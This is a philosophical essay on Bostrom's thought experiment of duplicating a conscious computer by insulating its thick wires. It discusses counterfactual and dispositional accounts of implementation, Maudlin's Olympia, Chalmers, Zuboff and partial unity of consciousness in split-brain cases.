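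One answer is that part of a wire doesn't count as a component of its own while it belongs to a larger wire. Similarly, a house minus one brick would be a house if it stood alone, but nobody thinks that every house contains thousands of other houses, each missing a different brick. On this rule, the sheet matters because it turns each half of the wire into a whole component. The rule is a sensible way to count components, but it doesn't follow from the dispositions of the copper.

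### A safety link that never acts

The two criteria agree about Bostrom's wire but disagree about some other cases. Suppose two computers in different cities run the mind program in lockstep, joined by a cable. A device on the cable compares their states. If they ever differed, it would immediately overwrite the second computer's state with the first's. But they never do, so it never overwrites anything.

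By the counterfactual criterion, these computers are not independent, because the device would force them back into agreement if someone gave them different inputs. There is therefore only one stream, and cutting the cable creates a second. By the dispositional criterion, each computer already has a complete set of components with their own dispositions, so there are two streams with or without the cable.

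The dispositional answer is much more plausible here, because it is hard to believe that someone could double the amount of experience in the world by tripping over a cable when neither computer does anything differently.

A defender of the counterfactual criterion could ask what each computer would do if the safety device weren't there. That gives two streams, as it should. But we could also ask what each half of the thick wire would do if no current could pass between them. Each would carry its own signal, so the undivided computer would already contain two streams and the sheet would not add one. To avoid this, the defender has to explain why we may ignore the safety device but not the copper in the middle of the wire. The obvious explanation is that the wire is a single component and the two computers are not, which is the same rule about components that the dispositional account needed.

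The criteria can also give different results when a computer has a fault. Suppose the upper half of an insulated computer contains an AND gate that would give the wrong output for the inputs 1 and 0, but the program never sends it those inputs. On a strict counterfactual standard, the upper half doesn't implement the program, because it would go wrong in some cases. Klein holds that a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, so for him the upper half is running it now. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Mallah, who requires counterfactuals, allows that a machine that would go wrong on other inputs still implements a related program, which may be enough for consciousness.

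### Was the circuit already divided?

In his exchange with Finney about the switchable divider, Newstrom held, as Bostrom later would, that insulating the divider turns one individual into two. He compared this to a cell that duplicates its internal parts and then divides. After the split, he argued, each side has access only to its own data, so the two sides are not seeing the same data even though their data are identical in content.

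But he also thought that if the electrons never cross the divider, the circuit was already divided. In his reply to Finney, he gave three possibilities for a circuit that had always been divided in this way. Either someone had loaded the software twice, once for each side, or only one side had software, or each side had different pieces of it, making two unrelated computers.

If the thick computer was always divided, there were already two individuals before step 1, so no step, however early, turned one into two. By calling the circuit already divided, Newstrom stops explaining how one individual becomes two and instead denies that there was ever only one.

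His argument about loading the software doesn't work either. Loading a 1 once into a double-width memory cell fills the cell's whole width, so each side can have a complete copy of the software after a single load.

Newstrom's underlying mistake is to treat electrons that don't cross as if they couldn't. A road with two lanes and no barrier between them is still one road on a day when nobody changes lanes, because if a lorry broke down in one lane, the cars behind it would go round. Finney described electrons that never cross, but he did not say that anything would stop them from crossing if part of the wire were blocked.

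Newstrom's answer would also give us far more than two streams. If current never crosses the middle of the wire, it doesn't cross a plane a quarter of the way up either, or any other plane that runs along the wire. A wire that we could divide into 1,000 strands would then already be 1,000 wires, and the computer would have 1,000 streams. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* raises a similar question in a footnote, which is whether the top halves of a computer's parts also implement the right program if the whole computer does, and whether the insulator is needed at all. Newstrom could have answered with Mallah's rule, under which strands that cannot carry different signals are not independent.

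Newstrom's conclusion can be defended more carefully. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a counterfactual counts only if the component behind it is active in the actual run. On this proposal, spare machinery that never does anything cannot help to make a system conscious. No current flows sideways through Bostrom's wire, so one could argue that the sideways connection is idle and doesn't join the halves. But the copper that would carry a current sideways already carries one lengthwise. We could remove the cable between the two cities without disturbing the signal, but we couldn't remove this copper. The proposal counts against the sheet only if an unused path through a working component is as idle as an unused component.

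## Can insulation that changes no current create a second stream?

The insulating sheet blocks a path that no current was taking, so every electron goes where it would have gone anyway. It is hard to see how this could create a second stream of experience. Finney (1998), in *Is the original alive?*, pressed Newstrom on this point.

We can set the objection out as an argument:

1. The number of streams in a machine at a given time depends only on what is physically happening in it at that time.
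2. Inserting the sheet changes nothing that is happening.
3. So there are as many streams after step 3 as there were before it.

This conclusion leaves open how many streams there are. If the thick computer has one stream, the insulated halves share one, which is Unification. But someone who accepts Duplication, and agrees that moving the halves apart adds no stream, will infer that the thick computer already had two.

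An example with pain shows how odd Bostrom's answer is. Suppose the mind in the computer is in agony and the sheet is already in place. On his view there are two streams of agony, and an engineer could end one by sliding the sheet out. This would halve the amount of pain, even though no signal would change and nobody would feel any relief.

Bostrom has to reject the first premise, which says that only activity counts, not things that are merely present. He can't deny the second, because he stipulated it when he set up the case. He can still claim that experience supervenes on the physical, since a wire with a sheet in it differs physically from a wire without one.

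### A machine whose spare parts never move

Tim Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) defended a premise of this kind. His supervenience thesis is that two systems engaged in the same physical activity over some period have the same kind of experience over that period, if they have any. He argued that this conflicts with two claims a computational theory of consciousness has to make. One is that running the right program on the right data is enough for a given experience, on any machine. The other is that nothing can have the experience without performing some nontrivial computation.

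To show the conflict, Maudlin starts with an ordinary machine, Klara, which runs a program that produces an experience such as a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, in three stages.

1. He works out which trough Klara uses at each moment of the run and lines the troughs up in that order. If Klara would return to an earlier trough, he puts another one further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together.
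2. He builds an arm that travels once along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara would have done. The arm does the same thing whatever the troughs contain, so it isn't performing a nontrivial computation.
3. He puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara. A wooden block holds each copy still, in the state that Klara would have reached by that point. If a trough held the wrong data, its float would move and pull out the block, and that copy would take over from the arm.

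Olympia would now respond correctly to any data, so it runs the program, and on the computational theory it has a toothache. But on this run the data are as expected, so the floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack and none of the spare copies moves. An arm just fills and empties some troughs, and the arm alone was not supposed to have any experience.

Maudlin then disables the spare machinery without touching it. He hangs a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy. If a float ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would turn a little and jam on the metal. Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other data, so on the computational theory the toothache has gone. He also imagines the chains rusting a little between runs. Once they are too weak to pull out a block, the theory implies that the same movement of the same arm no longer produces a toothache.

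The same thing could happen in a brain. Suppose a future scanner records every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the firing is exactly the same in both. Between the two periods, a surgeon cuts a connection that played no part in either. Maudlin thinks researchers would rightly infer that the person had the same experience both times, but a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time.

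Nobody could build Olympia without first working out every step of the program, so one might object that the toothache occurred then. But this doesn't explain how the piece of metal could make a difference, because the steps were worked out whether or not the metal is there.

Maudlin's argument leaves open the possibility that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, if its parts acted on one another as neurons do. So Bostrom's thick computer might still have a stream of experience, and we still have to say what the sheet does to it.

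### Dividing a stream or adding one

The insulating sheet looks very much like Maudlin's piece of metal. Each is a small addition that has no effect on the actual run and changes only what would have happened if the run had gone differently. So if adding the metal can't remove a toothache, it seems that adding the sheet can't create a second one.

But Maudlin's thesis is about kinds of experience, and two exactly similar toothaches are of the same kind. Applying it to the wire means extending it from what experience there is to how many streams there are. The extension is natural, but how many things there are sometimes depends on something that has no effect on what happens. A farmer who puts a fence across a meadow turns one field into two, even if no cow was ever going to cross the line. A defender of step 3 could say that streams are like fields. The sheet would then only divide what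 was already there, whereas Olympia's spare machinery would have to create a toothache.

The comparison with a fenced field is a good defence of the claim that the number of streams changes, but it doesn't support Bostrom's view that duplicating a painful stream makes things worse. Dividing a field with a fence doesn't give the farmer more grass. If the sheet divides a stream in the same way, sliding it into a computer in agony adds no pain, whereas Bostrom needs it to add to the total.

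Maudlin uses a comparison that he credits to Kevin Kelly. A ball rolls down a pinball table, and someone then removes a few pins that it never touched. If the ball starts again in the same way, it follows the same path and the physical explanation of that path is the same, although the ball would now behave differently if it started elsewhere. This shows that counterfactuals can change while the physical process stays the same, but not that the number of streams depends only on the process, which is what Bostrom and the objector disagree about.

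### Why a rock does not run every program

Computationalists have a reason to consider what a system would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that if only the actual sequence of states matters, a rock runs every program. Take a program that alternates between two states, as in ABABABA. Over seven minutes, a rock passes through seven slightly different physical states because outside radiation keeps altering it. If we label the odd-numbered states A and the even-numbered ones B, the rock has gone through ABABABA. With different labels, it would have run a different program.

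David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a machine implements a program only if it goes through the right states and would also make the right transitions from the states it never enters on that run. For programs without input, this condition is still too easy to satisfy, because any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set has enough states to do so. Chalmers therefore added that a program's variables must correspond to separate regions of the machine, each able to vary independently of the others.

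Chalmers mentions Maudlin's argument in a note and says it deserves a full treatment of its own. He can't simply accept it, because the unused transitions are what distinguish a computer from a rock.

Chalmers's account requires independence between the different parts of one implementation. The two halves of a thick wire can't vary independently, but they would belong to separate implementations, so this doesn't show that his account supports Bostrom. The upper half of one input wire can be at 1 while the upper half of another is at 0, and the upper half of the AND gate gives the right output for every combination. The upper halves of all the components therefore seem to meet his conditions before the sheet goes in, and so do the lower halves.

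Whether both halves implement the program before step 3 depends on how strictly we read one of Chalmers's conditions. He requires the machine to make the right transition however it reached its present state, perhaps with an exception for extraordinary circumstances in its surroundings. The lower half of the wire is part of the upper half's surroundings, and if someone forced it to a different voltage, the upper half could lose its signal. If we count this as a failure, the upper half doesn't implement the program until the sheet protects it, so there is one implementation before step 3 and two after. If we treat it as an extraordinary circumstance, like a hammer blow, there were at least two from the start.

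### Deleting what a robot never does

In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), Mark Bishop argues against Chalmers's requirement. (He is not the Forrest Bishop who doubted that the halves could match electrically.) He imagines a robot looking at a red square and vividly experiencing red. Its program has branches for all the other things it might have seen. Bishop deletes the unused branches one by one until only one path is left and the robot would report a red square whatever was in front of it. If the unused branches contributed to the experience, the red would have to fade or disappear along the way, even though the robot performs the same operations throughout.

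The argument resembles a sorites but doesn't rely on small steps, since deleting all the unused branches at once would also leave every operation unchanged.

Chalmers objected that the final robot is insensitive to its input and only acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answered with a broken camera. Suppose the memory holding the robot's current image jams on the red square. The robot can no longer respond to what is in front of it, but its program reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same. However, the program still has all its branches and would respond differently if someone changed the contents of the memory, which weakens Bishop's answer. Chalmers makes the same point about people who can't see, hear or move. They still have inputs deeper in the nervous system, because they would respond if something stimulated the optic nerve or the visual cortex. The jammed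 memory shows that a mind can do without sensitivity to the outside world, but not whether it can also do without sensitivity to changes inside it.

If Bishop is right that counterfactuals can't affect experience, the number of streams is the same before and after step 3. But he would not say that the number is two. Without counterfactuals, nothing prevents Putnam's rock from running the program too, so Bishop concludes that if running a program produced experience, every open physical system would have it. He takes this to refute functionalism.

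Bishop also concluded that computationalists who rely on counterfactuals can't be physicalists, because they allow non-physical differences alone to change experience. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a talk, disputes this, and the insulated wire supports the objection. The wire's halves would behave differently because of the sheet between them, which is a physical object. An unused branch of a program is likewise a physical pattern in the robot's memory. Bostrom can therefore rely on counterfactuals and remain a physicalist, but he still has to explain why a physical difference that affects nothing should matter to experience.

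### What Klein's account gives for the wire

Klein traces the dispute to a mismatch between consciousness, which seems to depend on activity, and computation, which depends on structure, including structure that does nothing during the run. His dispositional account removes the mismatch by making computation depend on activity too, so Olympia's spare copies are superfluous. But the sheet then seems superfluous as well, which is a problem for Bostrom. The account gives two streams both before and after step 3, unless we add the rule that part of a wire is not a component in its own right.

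In *Conscious Computations*, Valerie Hardcastle objected that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. If experience depends on the actual computations, the parts of the algorithm that a run never reaches are irrelevant, and presumably so is the path that the sheet blocks.

Klein returned to Maudlin's machine in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015). He accepts that Olympia computes but denies that claims about it threaten arguments about ordinary Turing machines, the simple tape-reading computers Maudlin had in mind. On his account, computational architectures differ in their basic operations, which are the most basic points at which someone can intervene. If we applied this to the wire, we would ask what an engineer can set separately, as with the circuit of two gates. This gives one stream and then two, as Bostrom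 wants.

The table assumes Duplication and counts one stream for each separate implementation.

| What decides the number of streams | Before step 3 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity alone, as in Maudlin's thesis when we extend it to numbers | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| Chalmers's conditions, if interference from the other half counts | 1 | 2 |
| Chalmers's conditions, if we set that interference aside | At least 2 | At least 2 |
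| Klein's changes in intrinsic properties | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| What an engineer can set separately | 1 | 2 |

### Replacing connections that were in use

If activity is what matters, we need to know which activity. The most permissive answer is that a brain only has to fire in the right pattern, whatever makes each neuron fire. Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) follows this answer to its logical conclusion.

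Scientists keep a young man's brain alive in a bath and stimulate it to give him pleasant experiences. One night a drunken watchman falls against the bath and splits the brain in two. Wires between the halves would delay the signals, so the scientists fit each half with a cartridge that plays back the impulses it would have received from the other. Neither half now affects the other, but every neuron fires as it would have in the intact brain, and the scientists assume that their friend is still enjoying himself. They see no reason to run both halves on the same day or in the same laboratory. Ten centuries later, the neurons have all been separated, each in its own bath with a person to look after it.

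Eventually one of these people realises that if only the firings matter, a single neuron of each type could replace all the neurons like it. It would need to fire only once, and neurons of every type are already firing in everybody's head. Every possible experience would therefore be occurring already, with or without the project. This would also destroy the case for the theory, because if so little physical activity is enough for every experience, nobody's experiences are good evidence about the physical world, including those of the scientists who discovered neurons.

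The story is good evidence that a stream needs actual causal links between its parts. The connections that the watchman broke were in use, because impulses had been crossing from one half of the brain to the other. In the thick computer, the causal links run lengthwise, from each gate to the next. The sheet doesn't touch them, so each half has a complete set both before and after step 3. The story therefore doesn't help to defend Bostrom, even though it seems to show that connections matter when the pattern of firing stays the same.

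Maudlin points out that a computationalist can object as soon as the scientists install the cartridges. From then on, it is no longer true that a neuron on one side would have stayed silent if its partner on the other side had not fired. He regards this as an advantage of computationalism, but uses Olympia to argue that such counterfactuals are not enough and active causal connections matter too. The objector to step 3 can agree, and require each part of a stream to act on the next. This requirement excludes Zuboff's scattered neurons without giving any role to an unused path.

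To test whether unused connections matter, we would have to change the story. Suppose the nerve fibres between the two halves of a healthy brain are silent for one second, and a surgeon cuts them during that second. If the halves share a stream because they can exchange signals, the cut creates a second stream at once. If only activity matters, the cut changes nothing until a signal fails to arrive. I suspect most of us feel sure that the metal between Olympia's gears is irrelevant, but few people will have a firm opinion about what happens in that second, and nobody could find out by asking the patient.

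### How many computers are in a thick wire?

Counting by activity alone brings back the surplus streams that Newstrom's answer led to, and there are more of them than one for each of 1,000 layers. Any block of neighbouring layers also carries the whole signal, from each single layer up to the full thickness. The number of such blocks is

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = (1,000 × 1,001) ÷ 2 = 500,500.

If the right activity is enough for a stream, and each block has its own, the computer has 500,500 overlapping streams at step 1. If someone shaved away half the thickness, as Finney imagined, the remaining 500 layers would form only 125,250 blocks, so about three quarters of the streams would end. If we counted only single layers, half the streams would end. The activity is the same whichever way we count, so we can't use it to decide which count is right.

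This is a case of the problem of the many, which Peter Unger raised in 1980 with the example of a cloud. A cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets have an equally good claim to be the cloud. It seems that either all of them are clouds, and there are millions where we saw one, or none of them is. Philosophers have proposed several solutions, but these work less well for streams than for clouds.

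David Lewis suggested that when things overlap almost completely, we can count them as one. This applies to many of the blocks. For example, layers 1 to 999 and layers 2 to 1,000 share 998 layers, so it is reasonable to treat them as the same computer. But layers 1 to 500 and layers 501 to 1,000, the two halves that Bostrom's sheet will separate, share none, so Lewis's suggestion gives no reason to count them as one.

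Others blame the vagueness of our language. We haven't decided exactly which droplets count as part of a cloud, but wherever we drew a precise boundary, there would be just one cloud there. This is plausible for clouds because where we draw the boundary makes no difference to the droplets, but it is less plausible for experience. If the activity in layers 1 to 500 is enough for a stream of pain, that pain exists however we use the word "stream".

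A more promising reply is the rule that stops a house minus one brick from counting as a second house. Philosophers call a kind that follows this rule maximal, and Theodore Sider has argued that consciousness is maximal too. The thick computer would then have a single stream, because each smaller block is part of a larger machine. But the objector must then explain why the two halves stop being part of a larger machine when the sheet goes in. They are as close together as before and carry the same currents. The only change is that current could no longer pass between them. So anyone who uses this reply to avoid 500,500 streams, but still wants two at the end, must say either that an unused connection affects the number, which the no-change objection was supposed to rule out, or that the number changes only at step 4, because of distance.

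Defenders of Unification don't have this problem, since all 500,500 blocks can share one stream. The no-change objection therefore fits best with the view Finney held in 1998, and it faces the same difficulties about copying pain and about evidence. For those who accept Duplication, the surplus streams are a strong reason to think that connections matter even when nothing is using them.

However, counterfactuals don't rule out every surplus mind. Oron Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* discusses cases in which one system implements several automata at once and so would seem to have different minds. Bostrom's wire is simpler because every block runs the same program, but a complete theory of implementation would have to deal with both kinds of case.

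### Electrons that do cross the middle

The objection assumes that no electron crosses the middle of the wire, which is false of real copper. Finney (1998), in *Is an exact duplicate "me"?*, allowed that a few might drift across because of thermal noise. But vast numbers cross in both directions all the time, because the electrons that carry a current in copper move in all directions at over a million metres per second, even though their average drift along the wire is usually less than a millimetre per second. The two flows cancel on average, so there is no net current, but an insulating sheet would turn all of these electrons back.

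A defender of step 3 could argue that whenever a random fluctuation leaves the upper half of the wire at a slightly higher voltage than the lower half, electrons crossing the middle even it out. The two halves are therefore constantly acting on each other, and the sheet stops this interaction. On this account, step 3 can create a second stream even if only activity matters.

But this activity makes no difference to the program. For a resistance of one ohm at room temperature, thermal noise over a bandwidth of one gigahertz is about four millionths of a volt, whereas digital signals are often around one volt. Each half would go through the same 1s and 0s whether or not the electrons crossed. The objector can therefore drop the idealisation and say that the sheet changes nothing that matters to the computation, which is all a computationalist should care about. Maudlin treats the pinball table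 similarly. The atoms in the untouched pins are always moving, but he notes that his point would be the same if matter were solid and inert.

In a post to an email list, Brent Meeker raised a different doubt about idealised cases. He said that Maudlin's argument depends on a classical world, whereas in a quantum world the counterfactuals always have some probability of coming true. In the wire, there would always be some chance that the current has to detour through the middle. But unless every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, no current will use that path in some runs, and we can still ask about those runs.

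Relying on the noise would also prove too much, because it would imply that there is only one stream at the end. The two computers at the end still affect each other very faintly through gravity and stray electric fields, however far apart they are. If exchanges too weak to alter a single bit were enough to join the two halves of a wire into one computer, they would join those two computers as well.

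## What happens if the components are insulated one at a time?

Bostrom describes two ways to break step 3 into smaller steps. In Case 1, an engineer completely insulates the components one at a time. In Case 2, she puts a very thin sheet through every component at once and slowly thickens it, which raises separate problems about imperfect insulators. Bostrom thinks Case 1 is not especially problematic. When only some components are insulated, part of the stream exists twice and the rest exists once, which we can call partial duplication.

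### A computer with every gate doubled

Bostrom starts with the smallest possible division. The engineer splits each gate and memory cell into two that work side by side, but leaves the wires between components whole. A signal splits as it enters a pair of gates, both gates perform the same operation, and their outputs join again in the next wire. Bostrom thinks there is still only one stream of experience at this stage.

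The two halves of the circuit aren't independent. Wherever two outputs join, a cross-link still lets the halves affect each other. If someone disconnected one gate of a pair, the other would still supply the next wire, and the computer would carry on as before.

The other reason is that each part that works separately performs only a single operation, such as turning a 1 into a 0 or reading one bit of memory. Bostrom thinks this is far too simple to produce experience, which depends on large numbers of such operations. This reason is more important than the first, because two machines that can back each other up, like the hospital's generators, are still two machines.

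### How part of a stream comes to exist twice

Next, the engineer also insulates the wire between two neighbouring gates, so signals pass through both gates before the halves rejoin. She keeps extending the separated segment. Bostrom thinks that fragments of a second stream begin to appear once the segment is large enough and has been separate for long enough compared with the computer's clock speed. For example, if the segment is the circuitry that makes the mind feel the warmth of its tea, there would be two feelings of warmth but still only one experience of hearing a motor outside.

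On Bostrom's view, any fragment of experience that exists twice exists fully both times, so neither feeling of warmth is fainter than the original or only partly there. Only the share of the stream that exists twice is a matter of degree, and it grows until the engineer has divided the whole computer and there are two complete streams.

According to Bostrom, a separated segment adds an experience if its computation would have produced one had the segment existed on its own. He says that "no new criterion is needed", because we would have to ask the same question about any small computer.

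The segment must also be insulated. Otherwise the upper half of the undivided computer would qualify too, and we would again have surplus streams.

It is less clear what "on its own" means for part of a computer. The warmth circuit gets its inputs from the rest of the machine, and without them it wouldn't perform the same computation. We have to imagine something else supplying the same signals, as the cartridges do in Zuboff's story of the divided brain. Someone who thinks every experience needs links to memory and attention will say that, even with those signals, the circuit wouldn't produce a feeling of warmth. On that view, hardly any segment short of the whole computer passes Bostrom's test, and the second stream appears late and almost complete.

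William James held that a unified consciousness is a single experience with complex content and contains no smaller experiences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001). If he is right, the original stream contains no separate feeling of warmth for the engineer to duplicate. Her separated circuit might still produce a small experience, but it would be a new one rather than a copy.

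### Insulating six components out of twelve

An invented example shows why the arrangement of the insulation matters. Suppose part of the computer is a chain of twelve components, numbered in order, in which the odd numbers are gates and the even numbers are wires. Suppose also that a second experience requires six adjacent insulated components. (Nobody thinks so few could be enough. Six stands in for a number that is probably enormous.)

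If the engineer insulates the six gates, the signals rejoin in every wire. The longest separated run is a single component, so there is no second experience. This is Bostrom's computer with every gate doubled. If she instead insulates components 1 to 6, she uses the same number of sheets but creates a run of six, so there is a second experience. The number of insulated components alone therefore doesn't determine whether there is a second experience.

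The order in which she works determines which sheet makes the difference:

| Order of insulation | Sheet that adds an experience | Longest run before it | Longest run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 in turn | 6th, on component 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 to 1 in turn | 6th, on component 7 | 5 | 6 |
| All the gates, then wires 2, 4, 6 and so on | 9th, on component 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 to 5, then 7 to 11, then 6 | 11th, on component 6 | 5 | 11 |

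No component is special, because which one completes a long enough run depends on the order in which the engineer insulates them. If the engineer works down from 12, the run is already long enough before component 6 is insulated. This helps Bostrom, because it would be very odd if one particular wire could create an experience.

The last row is less helpful to Bostrom, because it shows that the second stream doesn't have to grow gradually. The engineer can insulate ten of the twelve components without adding any experience, and the next sheet then creates a separated segment almost as long as the chain. In a single chain, one sheet can at most join two runs that are both just too short, which gives a segment a little under twice the minimum. But real circuits branch, and a wire that feeds many gates could join many runs at once. Bostrom's picture of small fragments slowly growing is right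 if the engineer works outwards from one place, but not for every order she could choose.

### How small and how brief can an experience be?

Bostrom is right that the question of how much computation is enough for experience isn't new. Anyone who thinks computers can be conscious has to answer it, even if no computer is ever divided. But nobody knows the answer, and this leads to a sorites in Case 1.

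Suppose the true minimum is *m* components. A separated segment of *m* components then produces a complete second experience, and one of *m* − 1 produces none. Joining two long runs changes a circuit substantially, so it isn't absurd that this should matter. It is much harder to believe that adding one gate to the end of a run could matter so much, especially if a gate is as simple as Bostrom says. Bostrom also finds sharp cut-offs implausible when he discusses computers with unreliable parts.

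He could say that the minimum is vague. For some segments, there would then be no fact about whether they add an experience. This is compatible with his claim that a fragment is duplicated either completely or not at all, because even if it were unsettled whether there is a second feeling of warmth, it wouldn't follow that there are one and a half.

Someone who thinks that even a single gate has a flicker of experience doesn't need to set a minimum number of gates, since each insulated gate would add another flicker. But a flicker isn't the same as feeling the warmth of a cup of tea, so we would still have to say how many gates must be insulated before there are two feelings of warmth.

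The same difficulty arises with time. Suppose the computer runs at a billion ticks per second and the shortest possible experience lasts a tenth of a second, or 100 million ticks. If the engineer slides the sheet out one tick early, there is no second experience, although she has shortened the separation by only a billionth of a second.

It is also unclear whether a second feeling of warmth exists halfway through that tenth of a second. If it does, the minimum was shorter than we supposed. If its existence depends on the sheet staying in for the rest of the interval, what exists now seems to depend on what the engineer does next. The best reply is that an experience occupies the whole interval and doesn't exist at any instant within it, just as nobody says a whole word in an instant. Pulling out the sheet early would then stop the second experience before it was complete.

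Loops in the computer create a further problem, because a segment's output can return to it. Suppose the outputs of the two warmth circuits join, pass through the rest of the machine and return to both circuits 1,000 ticks, or a millionth of a second, later. A fault in the upper circuit could then change the lower one's inputs, even though the sheet between them never moves. If separation means that neither circuit can influence the other, these two are separate for only a millionth of a second at a time.

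That standard is too strict, because two people in conversation keep influencing each other after short delays, and they still have two streams. But Bostrom then needs a rule for how much influence through the shared circuitry is too much for there to be two streams. A theory about which computations produce experience in a single machine might not provide that rule, so Case 1 may need a new criterion after all.

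### Two feelings of warmth and one sound

Suppose the engineer has separated the warmth circuit for long enough that there are two feelings of warmth and one sound of a motor. How are the three experiences related?

The two halves of the circuit are exactly alike, and both connect to the rest of the machine in the same way. This counts against the possibility that one feeling of warmth stays in the original stream while the other exists by itself, in a subject who feels nothing else. When someone slices a wire lengthwise, both halves were there from the start, so there is no reason to call either the original, although Bostrom's description of the parallel circuitry as "added" suggests that one of them is new.

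Another possibility is that the mind has both feelings of warmth together with the sound. It would not notice anything unusual, because the program hasn't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a rule from the philosopher Tim Bayne that excludes this possibility. Bayne distinguishes experiences by their subject, content and time, so one subject can't have two exactly similar experiences at once. If the half-divided computer has only one subject, the rule implies that there is only one feeling of warmth, whatever the engineer has done to the circuit.

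Bayne's reason is that distinguishing experiences by their physical basis would cut the link between experience and introspection. People who accept Duplication should find this less convincing than others do, because they already believe that the mind in one of two identical computers can't tell by introspection whether the other computer's stream exists.

The remaining answer is what philosophers call partial unity, which also came up when an engineer made the tea in one of two virtual worlds slightly warmer. The sound is experienced together with each feeling of warmth, but the two feelings, which are exactly alike in this case, are not experienced together with each other.

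Partial unity makes it difficult to count subjects. By Schwitzgebel and Nelson's test, the two feelings of warmth already give us two subjects, because each belongs to a different bundle. Now suppose the whole stream consists of ten fragments, and the engineer has separated the circuit for each one but left cross-links between them. Nothing pairs the upper feeling of warmth with the upper sound instead of the lower one. Every combination therefore forms a bundle, and the number of subjects is

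2¹⁰ = 1,024.

When she insulates the last cross-links, the upper fragments combine only with one another, and so do the lower ones, so the number of subjects falls from 1,024 to two. It is hard to believe that finishing the insulation gets rid of 1,022 subjects. The number of fragments, however, stays at 20. This is a good reason to follow Bostrom and ask how much of the stream exists twice, rather than count complete subjects during the division.

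### Experiences linked in a chain

Susan Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, gives a more exact account of partial unity. She calls two experiences co-conscious when they belong to one consciousness at the same time. We normally assume that this relation is transitive, so if *x* is co-conscious with *y*, and *y* with *z*, then *x* is co-conscious with *z*. A consciousness has strong unity if each of its experiences is co-conscious with every other, and only weak unity if some pairs are not.

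Hurley first described weak unity by saying that each experience is co-conscious with some other. Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, pointed out that this definition was too loose. Even in a completely divided mind, each experience on the left could be co-conscious with others on the left, and likewise on the right. He therefore required a chain between any two experiences, in which each is co-conscious with the next. On this definition, the two feelings of warmth and the sound make up one weakly unified consciousness, because the sound links the two feelings. The experiences of two separate computers do not, because no chain connects them.

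Hurley's main example starts from Justine Sergent's experiments on split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. Sergent showed a different numeral to each hemisphere. When she asked whether the two were the same, the patients did no better than chance. But they could very easily indicate which number was higher, which is puzzling, because if one number is higher than the other, the two can't be the same.

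Hurley then imagines a patient whose right hemisphere sees a 6 while the left sees a 7. The patient's experiences might form this chain:

- a number on the left looks like a 6;
- the number on the left is the lower one;
- the number on the right is the higher one;
- a number on the right looks like a 7.

Each experience is co-conscious with the next, but the 6 and the 7 are not co-conscious with each other. Hurley presents the case as hypothetical, because some of the information in Sergent's real patients may have been unconscious.

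She also points out that each hemisphere might instead have its own complete experience of the comparison. There would then be two strongly unified streams with some matching contents. The patient could not tell these possibilities apart, because an experience feels the same whether or not it is shared. So either something outside the experiences settles which description is right, or there is no fact about which one is.

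Bostrom's computer seems to provide what is missing, because the engineer can look at the wiring. The circuit for the motor is whole and the circuit for the warmth is divided, which suggests one experience of the motor's sound and two of warmth. Hurley would warn against reading the structure of consciousness so directly from the hardware. She mentions that people born without the connection that surgeons cut in split-brain patients pass almost all the tests those patients fail.

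Lockwood replies that we should look for the physical basis of unity in the physical basis of consciousness itself. A computationalist thinks that basis is the running of a program, so it's reasonable to look at which parts of the hardware run their parts of the program separately. This supports Bostrom's way of counting only for someone who already agrees that insulation separates one run from another.

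### Can we imagine partial unity?

Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, says that a subject's consciousness is unified when a single experience includes all the others. A partially unified subject has no such total experience, so there is no single thing it is like to be that subject. Many people find this impossible to imagine. Lockwood had defended partial unity, but he admitted that he couldn't imagine it either, unless it was like a more extreme form of his own absent-mindedness.

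Our failure to imagine partial unity doesn't show that it's impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Schechter answers that we can't imagine having two separate streams from a single point of view either, and few people would rule out two streams for that reason. In the half-divided computer, we can easily imagine either feeling of warmth together with the sound. We fail only when we try to take up both points of view at once, as we should expect if nobody has them both together.

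Schechter has a different objection to partial unity. If there are two subjects, a shared experience would belong to both, but she thinks an experience's identity depends partly on whose it is. One possible reply, from the encyclopedia, is that two subjects might have overlapping physical bases, and that the overlap might be enough to produce an experience. In Bostrom's computer, for example, the upper warmth circuit and the undivided remainder make up a complete computer, and so do the lower warmth circuit and the same remainder. If these are two subjects, they share the motor circuit, and it's no stranger for them to share the experience of the sound.

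### Cutting a brain one fibre at a time

Lockwood came to the idea of partial unity by trying to imagine a surgeon very gradually severing his corpus callosum while he was conscious. The corpus callosum is the main bundle of fibres between the two hemispheres, and The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* puts their number at about 200 million. If there is one consciousness before the operation and there are two afterwards, the transition needs an explanation. Lockwood suggested that the links between experiences break one after another, so that some pairs of experiences are no longer had together while others still are.

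By 1994, he was less sure. He suspected that connections lower in the brain might keep the two sides weakly unified even after the surgeon had cut every fibre. He also doubted whether weak unity made sense at all.

Real operations give some support to the idea that the arrangement of the cuts matters as well as their number. Bayne reports that patients tend to show the classic split-brain symptoms when surgeons cut one end of the bundle connecting the hemispheres, but only minimal symptoms when they cut just the other end. Hurley imagines a patient who has lost only a small part of the bundle and shows very few failures of integration. She thinks it would be odd if those few failures meant that the patient's entire consciousness had split in two.

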